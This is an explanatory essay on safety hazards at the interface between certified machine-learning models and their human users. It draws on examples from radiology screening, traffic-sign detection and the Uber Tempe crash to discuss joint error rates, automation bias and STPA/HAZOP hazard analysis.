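# Hazards between a certified machine-learning model and the people who use its outputs

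## What a model's approval covers and where the interface begins

People in cars and hospitals increasingly act on the outputs of machine-learning models, and aircraft makers are working towards the same thing. For example, a driver may brake at a warning, or a radiologist may look again at a marked patch of a scan. Before such a model enters service, a regulator or outside assessor must accept it, or its maker must declare it acceptable. "Certified" is used loosely here for all three. People receive the certified model's outputs through an interface, which includes thresholds, filters, screens, sounds, wording, controls and instructions. Harm can start in the interface even when the model meets every requirement.

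In a hypothetical case, a model that looks for lung nodules correctly flags an early tumour on a chest X-ray, with a score of 0.71. The hospital's viewing software draws an amber box around the spot because it reserves red for scores above 0.8. The radiologist spent years using a different product, in which amber meant that the image was too poor for a reliable result. So the radiologist discounts the box, finds nothing convincing among the ribs and vessels, and reports the X-ray as clear.

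### From output to action

The case runs through six steps, and any such system has some version of them:

1. Raw output. The model computes 0.71.
2. Processing. Software compares the score with its thresholds. In other systems it also smooths outputs over time or suppresses some of them.
3. Presentation. The viewer draws an amber box.
4. Perception. The radiologist notices the box, which on a second monitor in a bright room might not have happened.
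5. Interpretation. The radiologist takes amber for a remark about image quality.
6. Action. The radiologist signs the report.

The interface begins as soon as the model outputs the score. The operator (the person who acts on the output) performs steps 4 and 5 mentally, but colours, wording and training influence them.

Step 2 is the easiest to overlook, because from outside it looks like part of the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a pedestrian detector that cannot meet its 80% accuracy requirement on every video frame, so the surrounding system takes the majority result over a series of frames. If each frame were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. The true gain is smaller because real errors cluster. A van that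 hides a pedestrian in one frame usually hides them in the next. The vote also adds a delay, since a pedestrian who steps into view has to appear in at least three frames before the system registers them. A driver watching a display fed by that system therefore sees results that are more accurate than the model's own output but arrive later.

### What component assurance delivers

Component assurance is the evidence and argument that an ML component (the trained model plus the software that runs it) meets its requirements. Guidance by Hawkins and colleagues describes one well-documented way to produce it, the University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). AMLAS has six stages, which developers repeat as findings come in.

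| Stage | What it produces |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, worded without reference to any learning technique |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, with a check by expert review or simulation that they capture the stage 1 requirements |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, separate development, internal test and verification sets, and a log of how the team made them |
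| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on data kept apart from development, sometimes with mathematical proof of limited properties |
| 6. Deployment | A record of assumptions or expected errors, integration test results, and arrangements for monitoring |

Together, the stages also produce a safety case for the component, with each stage contributing a part. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

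The top claim in the AMLAS argument is only that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. The claim comes with an explicit assumption that the system safety process identified those requirements correctly, and the evidence for this assumption belongs in the safety case for the whole system. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) also place system-level testing and safety assessment outside the method. They tell users to combine AMLAS with wider guidance, such as ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction.

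Hawkins and colleagues tell analysts using AMLAS to consider human oversight when they allocate requirements to the component. They single out automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* puts such human-factors requirements among the system requirements that a team must settle before stage 1. The method therefore depends on human-factors work done before it starts. If nobody has considered what amber means to a radiologist by then, no requirement will cover it. Stage 6 might still expose the problem, since the York guidance gives the example of a six-month hospital trial in which clinicians can override the system. But the team judges the integration tests against the written safety requirements, so the tests have no pass criterion for a hazard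 those requirements don't cover.

### A stop sign at 80 metres

Numbers make it easier to see how requirements are passed down to a component. ISO/PAS 8800 is a published specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies part of it to a camera-based traffic sign detector.

The analysis starts with the vehicle. Safety engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles they can accept. Dividing by the number of signs the vehicle should meet in that distance gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera films each sign in many frames, so the engineers can then work out how many of those frames need a correct detection, given the frame rate and the way the decision software combines results. Assumptions about top speed and worst-case braking fix the distance.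 Three requirements come out:

- The component detects a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
- It reports a stop sign where none exists in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins then translates these into a form developers can train and test against. The component must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a composite score for finding objects, locating them accurately and avoiding false detections. It must hold that score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign.

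In this design the detections go to an object database, then to decision software, then to the brakes and steering. The chain has no driver display, which is reasonable for a vehicle that drives itself. But a carmaker might reuse the component to light a stop-sign warning on a dashboard (the figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from Hawkins). At 60 km/h a car covers 16.7 metres a second, and braking at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared takes about 46 metres. If the component detects the sign from 80 metres away, that leaves 34 metres, or two seconds, before braking must begin. Automatic braking with a half-second delay would stop the car well short of the sign, but a driver who needs two and a half seconds to notice the icon, understand it and press the pedal would stop 8 metres past it.

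The effect of the limit on false detections also depends on what receives the output. At ten frames a second, an error rate just under 1% per frame allows roughly one false detection every ten seconds. Decision software that waits for several agreeing frames can discard most of these. A display that shows every detection would briefly show signs that do not exist, and the driver would soon stop looking at it. The component meets its requirements in both vehicles, so the difference would not show up in any test of the component alone.

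ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report up to the wider vehicle project any requirement that the component fails to meet, or meets for only part of its possible inputs. But the dashboard team needs information passed down to it, namely a list of what was assumed, when the requirements were written, about whatever receives the output.

### What "certified" means in each sector

In aviation, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issues a type certificate once the applicant has shown that an aircraft's design complies with the airworthiness rules. Those rules cover cockpit displays, controls and alerts as well as structures and engines. Regulators would normally accept a learned component as part of such a design, so they scrutinize the interface more in aviation than in the other two sectors.

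People often confuse the routes by which medical devices reach the market. In the United States, many devices go through 510(k) clearance, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds a device substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Approval is a separate outcome for devices that need a premarket approval application, as the law firm Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022) explains. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*, a finding of equivalence "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a maker who implies that it does is misbranding the device. In the European Union, the maker carries out a conformity assessment and applies the CE mark. For higher-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body must first examine the evidence.

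Approval also applies to a particular use. Paige Prostate is a set of tools that look for cancer in digitised biopsy slides. According to *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025), the FDA accepted its detection module only as a second read, meaning pathologists form their own judgement before they see the output. The British and European marks also cover concurrent reading, in which the output is available from the start. The European version also adds a tissue map, an overlay that fogs out tissue the model does not flag as suspicious. Someone reading a safety argument that calls Paige Prostate certified therefore needs to know which use and which display the certification covers.

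US carmakers certify their own vehicles. Under the US Code's *Certification of compliance*, the manufacturer certifies to the dealer at delivery that the vehicle meets the applicable federal safety standards, and attaches a permanent label to show it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards but does not approve vehicles. NHTSA (2020) describes the standards as a minimum threshold of performance. According to *OVSC Mission*, a 2013 account of NHTSA's compliance office, the agency picks new vehicles at random each year and has contractors test them.

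A buyer can learn even less from the label on a car with partial driving automation, also known as Level 2. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, and listed among the safety issues an "overall lack of federal guidelines" for putting such systems into cars (NTSB, 2026). Because there is no federal standard for these systems, a manufacturer cannot certify that a car meets one, so the label is poor evidence that the driver can supervise the system.

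### Telling an interface hazard from a model error and from careless use

A hazard is a potential source of harm, a definition Jia and colleagues take from the medical-device risk standard. An interface hazard is a condition that can lead to harm because of how an output is processed, shown, timed or understood, even when the model meets its requirements.

One can test whether the interface contributed to an operator's mistake by holding the model's output fixed and varying how it is presented. If another colour, delay or phrase would have led a competent, attentive operator to the right action, the interface contributed. A model error is a wrong output, and even a fully compliant component can produce one, since the stop-sign requirement tolerates misses in one frame out of twenty. Both problems can occur together, as when a model errs and the display hides the evidence that would have let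 the operator notice.

Jia and colleagues describe a real incident that involved both the model and the interface. In an earlier retrospective study of Paige Prostate, a pathologist had correctly read a slide as cancerous. The tool also classified the slide as cancerous, but the single spot it highlighted was benign, and the pathologist changed the reading to benign. This was partly a model error, because the highlighted spot is itself a model output. But the model's classification of the whole slide was correct, and showing only one spot was a presentation decision. The tissue map, which came later, makes this mistake less likely because it shows all the tissue the model flags as suspicious, but it can also mark too much or too little, which creates new hazards.

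The incident shows that a correct answer from the tool can lead an expert to abandon a correct reading, but not how often this happens. Jia and colleagues rate the severity of a misplaced spot as negligible based on deployment experience so far, and would revise the rating if pathologists began to search the rest of the slide less carefully. The rating is a qualitative judgement by a team that included Paige staff. More recent evidence is favourable. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) reports on live use of the tool at three hospital trusts and concludes that routine diagnosis can safely incorporate it.

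One of those trusts faced a clearer example of an interface hazard. The hospital wanted patient identities removed before slides went to Paige, which meant results could return to the wrong patient's record and mislead even if the model's output was flawless. The hospital addressed this risk with a unique link for each patient.

Use is careless when the interface gave the operator everything necessary and the operator disregarded it, for instance by signing reports without opening the images. This explanation should be treated with suspicion, because although one radiologist who misreads amber may be careless, the colour is at fault if a fifth of the department misreads it. Some failures to challenge a model have little to do with carelessness or the interface. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) points to workplaces where people do not feel safe disagreeing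 with the AI, a problem that redesigning the screen will not fix.

### What accidents with conventional automation can show

Much of the best-documented evidence about misled operators comes from aviation accidents involving conventional automation, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. These accidents are still relevant to machine learning because most of the path is the same. A pilot reading a display cannot tell whether a formula or a neural network produced the number on it. Missed alerts, misread modes and misplaced trust arise in steps 3 to 6, where the origin of the output matters least.

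The comparison weakens at the first two steps. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that data specify what a learned component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete. Verification has to rely on testing, and the models make more mistakes in uncommon situations than in common ones. An operator may therefore see a long run of correct outputs and then a wrong one in a situation where the operator also has little experience. Hand-written automation fails too, but engineers can often state the trigger in advance, and pilots can train for it.

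So an aviation accident is a good reason to add a hazard to the list for a learned system, but it can't be used to estimate that hazard's probability. Remedies that depend on teaching operators when the machine fails probably carry over only in part. They can still help with some failures. For example, Jia and colleagues found that Paige Prostate may mark too much tissue when biopsy cores lie very close together on a slide, which a pathologist can learn to watch for.

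## Calculating the error rate of the model and its user together

The evidence used to certify a model usually includes an error rate for the model alone. But patients and passengers are affected by the joint error rate, which is how often the model and its operator together reach the wrong result. The joint rate can be much higher than the model's own rate, and sometimes higher than the operator's rate without any model.

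Consider a screening programme in which a model flags suspicious X-rays and a radiologist (the reader) decides which patients to recall for further tests. A cancer can slip through in two ways. Either the model misses it and the reader does not find it unprompted, or the model flags it and the reader dismisses the flag. No single cancer can slip through both ways, so the two probabilities add:

P(miss) = P(model misses) × P(reader misses, given the model misses) + P(model flags) × P(reader misses, given the model flags)

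*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) uses this formula to model computer-aided breast screening. The formula holds however the software influences the reader, because any influence only changes the values of the two reader terms. A formula of the same form gives the rate of unnecessary recalls. A full analysis needs both rates, because a reader could avoid missing any cancers by recalling everyone.

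Component assurance covers P(model misses), and therefore P(model flags), because the two add up to one. The other two probabilities describe the reader. They depend on the display, the workload, the reader's training and what the reader has come to expect of the model, so testing the model alone cannot bound them.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical programme, the model misses 10% of cancers and a reader working alone misses 20%. Readers who use the model dismiss 5% of its correct flags. The table shows the results for 1,000 cancers.

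| Arrangement | Model and reader both miss | Reader dismisses a correct flag | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | – | – | 200 (20%) |
| Reader and model err independently | 20 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 65 (6.5%) |
| Readers miss 70% of what the model misses | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 115 (11.5%) |
| The same, with a worse display that raises dismissals to 15% | 70 of 100 | 135 of 900 | 205 (20.5%) |

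Multiplying the two separate miss rates gives a combined miss rate of 2%. The true figure is 6% even when the errors are independent, because readers dismiss some correct flags. All three rows that include a model use the same one, which finds 90% of cancers, yet the hospital in the last row does slightly worse than it would with no model.

If the developer responds to the last row by halving the model's miss rate to 5%, the joint miss rate falls only to about 17.8%, whereas going back to the better display would lower it to 11.5%. Even a perfect model would leave 15% of cancers undetected, because readers would still dismiss that share of correct flags. Strigini and colleagues point out that no improvement to the machine can lower the joint miss rate beyond this limit unless the readers' behaviour also changes.

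### Why the errors overlap

The independent case assumes that the reader finds 80% of the cancers the model misses, the same share as for other cancers. That is unlikely, because a faint tumour behind dense tissue is hard for both the model and the reader to detect.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 80% of cancers are easy and 20% are hard. The model misses 2.5% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. The unaided reader misses 7.5% and 70%, or 20% overall. Suppose also that their errors are independent within each group. Both then miss about 0.2% of the easy cancers and 28% of the hard ones, or 5.75% of all cancers. The reader therefore misses 57.5% of the cancers the model misses, though neither has influenced the other. Strigini and colleagues express the difference between this joint miss rate and the product of the two separate rates as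 the covariance between a case's difficulty for the model and its difficulty for the reader. Designers should want a negative covariance, which would mean that each tends to succeed where the other fails.

Real figures from breast screening are similar. In a British trial by Taylor and colleagues, 50 readers judged 180 sets of mammograms (breast X-rays), 60 of which showed cancer. They judged each set once with and once without R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection tool that marks areas for the reader to examine with "prompts". Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005). Without the tool, readers got 741 of 2,994 decisions about cancers wrong, or 24.7%. Only 314 of those errors were on cancers that the tool correctly prompted. If readers had acted on every correct prompt and missed no additional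 cancers, the miss rate would have fallen to 14.3%. The tool missed about a quarter of the cancers, so if its errors had been independent of the readers' errors, the rate could have fallen to about 6%.

*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reports that the tool missed 15 cancers. On that count, readers who saw no prompts missed about 57% of these cancers and 14% of the others. The paper also splits the 60 cancers by how many unaided readers missed them. The tool correctly prompted 82% of the 45 easier cancers but only 27% of the 15 harder ones. The way the analysts defined the groups does not force that drop, so it is good evidence that the same cases are hard for both the tool and the readers.

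### What readers do when no flag appears

Overlap can also come from the reader's reaction to the model. The trial included too few cancers without a correct prompt to measure this. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty had cancer, and the tool had missed 20 of those. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the tool's output. They recalled so few of the cancers that the team recruited 19 other readers of similar experience to judge the same cases without the output.

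| Cancers in the test set | Recalled with the tool | Recalled without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool marked the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Tool marked only wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Tool marked nothing (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All (30) | 52% | 68% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding them narrows the overall gap, to 61% against 73%, but the difference is still statistically significant.

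The comparison has weaknesses. The team planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so it could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the tool also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, where a prompt ought to help, and recalled slightly fewer healthy patients. Neither difference was significant, but these readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Still, general reluctance doesn't easily explain why the gap was 25 points for unmarked cancers and 9 for correctly marked ones.

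The tool also missed a much larger share of the cancers in the test set than in the trial, where readers had learned to expect a sensitive tool. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the same share as before, and five found its prompts more useful. The study is therefore good evidence that a missing prompt can mislead experts, but not of how often this happens in a clinic.

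A missing prompt could lead to a reader's error in at least two ways. The reader may search an unmarked image less thoroughly, or may search it just as well, notice something ambiguous, and take the missing prompt as a reason to dismiss it. The 2005 paper by Alberdi and colleagues reports no evidence of the first in these studies, but researchers who watched readers at work did see the second. The tool's makers intended it only to draw attention to features, not to help classify them.

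Users have some reason to treat a missing prompt as a sign that an image is normal. In one evaluation the tool placed about two prompts on the average case, and most prompts in screening are false, so an image with none was more likely to be normal. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) warn in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that people who call such behaviour "over-reliance" may misunderstand it.

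Both mechanisms raise the same term in the formula. In the invented example, they could account for the rise from the 57.5% that difficulty alone produces to the 70% in the table. But they need different remedies. Readers in the trial were told to look at the films before the prompts, which may protect the search but does little for a reader who then drops a correct suspicion because the tool did not mark it.

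### Opposite effects that cancel out

Taylor and colleagues found that the tool had no significant effect on the share of cancers recalled or the share of healthy patients recalled. Later analyses of the same data make it very unlikely that this was because readers ignored the prompts.

Alberdi and colleagues looked at cancers on which a reader's decisions with and without the tool differed. When the tool had prompted correctly, readers decided better with it 147 times and worse 113 times. When the tool had missed the cancer, they decided better with it 73 times and worse 89 times. The net gain was 18 correct decisions out of nearly 3,000. Much of the switching is probably ordinary inconsistency, since experts often judge the same image differently on another day. But the balance between better and worse decisions depended on whether the tool was right, and chance doesn't readily explain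 that difference (p = 0.027).

*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) found the same pattern in a finer analysis, which used 2,889 of the readers' paper reports to see which spots they had marked. With the tool, readers marked the cancer features it correctly prompted 1.6 percentage points more often and the remaining cancer features 4.7 points less often. Among the less obvious cancers, about 13.5% of recalls were based on a harmless spot rather than the cancer, both with and without the tool. A miss rate calculated per patient counts these recalls as successes, so an analyst needs to decide beforehand whether they should count.

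The effect may also depend on the reader. Povyakalo and colleagues estimate that the tool raised the share of easier cancers recalled by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 readers who were less able to tell cancers from normal cases. They estimate that it lowered the share of harder cancers recalled by 14.5 points among the six best readers. The analysts drew the dividing lines after seeing the pattern, and the second figure is based on only those six readers and 15 cancers, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, a hospital with unusually strong readers could recall fewer of the harder cancers after adopting a tool that made no measurable difference overall in the trial.

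The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to today's detectors, because ImageChecker is far older. The formula still applies, but someone has to measure its reader terms again for each product.

### From the trial to the clinic

Those measurements usually come from a test set whose mix of cases differs from the mix in practice. Fewer than 1% of people screened have cancer, so researchers add extra cancer cases to keep a trial short. Strigini and colleagues use an invented but realistic example to show how to adjust for this difference.

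| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the clinic | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses, given the tool misses | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses, given the tool flags | 14% | 40% |

Applying the formula to each column and weighting by the mix gives a joint miss rate of 23.5% in the trial and 18.9% in the clinic.

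Suppose the developer can cut the tool's miss rate tenfold on either easy or difficult cancers. In the clinic, improving the tool on easy cancers would lower its own miss rate from 10.4% to 4.7%, while improving it on difficult cancers would lower that rate only to 6.7%. A team that looked at the tool alone would choose to improve it on easy cancers. But this would lower the joint miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while improving the tool on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. The reader does nearly as well on easy cancers without a flag as with one, so extra flags there achieve little.

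This calculation assumes that the readers' behaviour stays the same, which is reasonable for small changes to the tool. But over time readers may grow complacent or learn to spot the tool's typical failures, and a large update may change how much they rely on it. After such an update, the old figures for readers may no longer hold and need checking.

### What averages over many systems can show

In the third row of the worked example, the pair misses 11.5% of cancers, which is better than the reader alone (20%) but worse than the model alone (10%). Experiments often produce this result. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 on Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. But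 they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% on the reviews and from 81% to 90% on the birds. People who are good at a task may also know better when to overrule the AI, which would explain the difference.

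Readers may also give AI too little weight. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own reading. An assessor who multiplies the model's miss rate by the reader's also makes the mistake of assuming independence.

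In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Other arrangements can do better. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone because the two made systematically different errors. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, say such gains are well documented when people and AI judge independently and a statistical rule combines their answers. Because people in that arrangement judge without seeing the AI's output, a missing flag cannot reassure them.

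The most recent update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), still finds a shortfall. There had been some reason to hope it was fading, because the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. *AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI and shares almost no studies with the 2024 meta-analysis. Across 171 comparisons, people with AI fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52), though they outperformed people alone by 0.53. AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain errors.

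Berger and colleagues argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind it include conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right. When the AI explained its outputs and participants got such feedback, the person and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. No experiment varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Screening also offers little feedback. Routine screening had originally missed a third of the cancers in the British trial, and such cancers come to light only later. The experiments without feedback may therefore be more realistic for screening.

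None of these averages can replace measuring a particular product. In the 2024 analysis, about 98% of the variation between results came from something other than sampling error, and the tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices. Hedges' g also doesn't give the probability of missing a cancer, and it treats a gain in speed like a gain in accuracy. A process with higher overall accuracy can even be less safe. As Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, it may be worth keeping a person in the process who lowers average accuracy but catches rare, very harmful errors.

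Often, nobody has measured the reader terms for the product being assessed. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers mostly measure the interaction through users' perceptions, trust and attitudes, none of which fits into the formula. Without measurements, an assessor can still calculate a range. If the invented model misses 10% of cancers, readers miss 20% to 100% of those, and they dismiss 5% to 15% of correct flags, the joint miss rate is between 6.5% and 23.5%. The reader alone misses 20%, which falls within that range, so the model's error rate is not enough to determine whether adding the model helps.

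## Finding hazards on the path from output to action

A joint error rate can show that readers dismiss 15% of correct flags, but not why. An analyst can look for the reasons before anyone has used the product by going through the design in a fixed order and asking how each step could go wrong. The analyst can start from the operator's decisions and work back to the information behind them, or start from each piece of information and ask what could be wrong with it.

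### Starting from decisions: STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats an accident as a failure of control, in which someone or something took an unsafe action or a safe action had no effect. This can happen even if no part breaks. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the analysis into four steps, which we can illustrate with an invented example using the chest X-ray tool from the opening case.

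The analyst first lists the losses to prevent. For the X-ray tool, these could be harm from late treatment and harm from an unnecessary procedure. Next come the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough:

- H1: A patient's report says "clear" although the X-ray shows signs of serious disease.
- H2: A patient without disease is waiting for a biopsy.

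STPA defines "hazard" more narrowly than the medical-device standard does. In STPA, a misread amber box is a possible cause of H1, and the analyst should identify it only in the last step. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who name components or operator errors while defining hazards tend to overlook less obvious causes. They recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, for example that no X-ray that shows signs of serious disease may be reported as "clear".

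The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. In the example, the imaging department sets the score thresholds and trains the radiologists. The radiologist signs reports and orders scans, using the image, the tool's boxes and the patient's history. The diagram can already expose a flaw. In this case, the department gets no feedback on how often radiologists dismiss correct flags, so it cannot judge whether its thresholds work.

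In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities:

- Not taking the action. The radiologist does not order a follow-up scan when the X-ray shows a suspicious nodule (H1).
- Taking it. The radiologist signs a clear report when the X-ray shows a suspicious nodule (H1).
- Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order. The radiologist signs before the tool's result arrives, having overlooked a nodule that the tool will flag (H1).
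- Stopping too soon or continuing too long. This applies only to actions that last, such as braking.

Each entry must describe the context as it actually is, not as the operator believes it to be. An entry stays on the list even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. For example, the analyst can't remove a missed nodule from the list just because a second radiologist will read the X-ray.

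In the fourth step, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could happen. The operator may follow a flawed procedure, obey an unsafe instruction or misunderstand the situation. For an interface, misunderstanding usually deserves the most time. Leveson and Thomas trace it to information that is incorrect, that is correct but misread or ignored, that arrives late or never, or that the design does not provide. With the amber box, the operator misreads correct information. The analyst must also ask how a correct action could fail to take effect, for instance if the booking system loses the radiologist's order for a scan.

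### Adding what the operator believes

"The radiologist misreads the box" is still a thin explanation. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, extended STPA to explain why an unsafe action can seem appropriate to the person taking it. The handbook lists four subjects on which an operator's beliefs can be wrong, and each suggests questions about the X-ray tool:

- The thing under control. Does the radiologist believe this patient is at low risk?
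- The automation. Does the radiologist believe that the tool has finished, that it looks for every disease, or that amber means a poor image?
- The environment. Does the radiologist believe the room is dark enough to show a faint nodule?
- Other people and systems in control. Does the radiologist believe a colleague will check the report?

For each belief, the analyst asks what could produce it and what would correct it in time.

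The handbook describes how a Tupolev with conventional automation crashed while landing in Moscow in 2012. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots reasonably believed they would deploy as usual, and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The power instead drove the aircraft forward into a highway embankment. Applying power was the right action for the situation the pilots believed they were in, so retraining them to do it more promptly would have made things worse.

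Mistaken beliefs about a system's mode cause similar trouble. France and Thomas demonstrated their extension on Air France 447, another accident with conventional automation. Ice on a pressure probe left the autopilot without a usable speed reading, so it switched off. The flight-control software kept running, but in a mode without stall protection. A pilot who believes that protection is still active may think it safe to raise the nose. France's thesis *Engineering for humans* also uses the extension to compare how different designs would affect safety through the operator's behaviour. A team could compare two candidate displays this way before building either.

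### Starting from information: guide words

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is a team brainstorming technique from the 1960s. The team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a design and asks what would happen. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems. Its five guide words cover information that fails to arrive, arrives when nothing called for it, arrives early, arrives late or has the wrong value.

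For an interface, a practical list of guide words is "absent", "late", "early", "wrong", "outdated", "attached to the wrong object or patient" and "misread". The last three are listed separately from "wrong" because the value itself may be correct. For example, a bounding box can be accurate for yesterday's X-ray or for the next patient's. The analyst follows the path from raw output to action and applies every guide word to whatever passes from one step to the next. For each plausible deviation, the analyst records the causes, the effects, any existing protection and a proposed change. Under "late", for instance, the analyst might record a result that sits in a queue until after the radiologist has signed the report and that nobody reads if nothing draws attention to it.

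Guide words are good at finding faults in information that the design already provides. They are weaker when the design leaves something out, because the team has nothing to apply the words to. STPA finds such gaps more easily because it starts from what the operator needs to know. It is also better at finding conflicts between two controllers, and cases where every message is correct and on time but the operator still has a reason to act unsafely. But an analyst who concentrates on decisions may write "the result arrives late" and stop there. According to the handbook, such a scenario is unfinished until it explains the delay, and guide words lead to that explanation sooner.

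Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that STPA found every scenario that HAZOP and other older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of giving the results, so this is weak evidence for dropping guide words.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The automated driving system was still in development and uncertified, so the crash does not show a compliant model contributing to harm. It is useful to a hazard analyst because the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the software's outputs to a tenth of a second.

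| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar, at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
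| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's way | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way | Steering plan no longer possible; one-second suppression begins, with no alert |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way | Suppression ends; first alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's way | Operator turns the wheel |

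The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was moving across the road. It also never assumed that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk meant to cross. It could infer that someone was crossing only by tracking them steadily as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

Uber deliberately made the software hold back braking for one second in an emergency, because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The software declared an emergency when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or applying the brakes very abruptly. During the delay, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If braking within those limits could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake.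 Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

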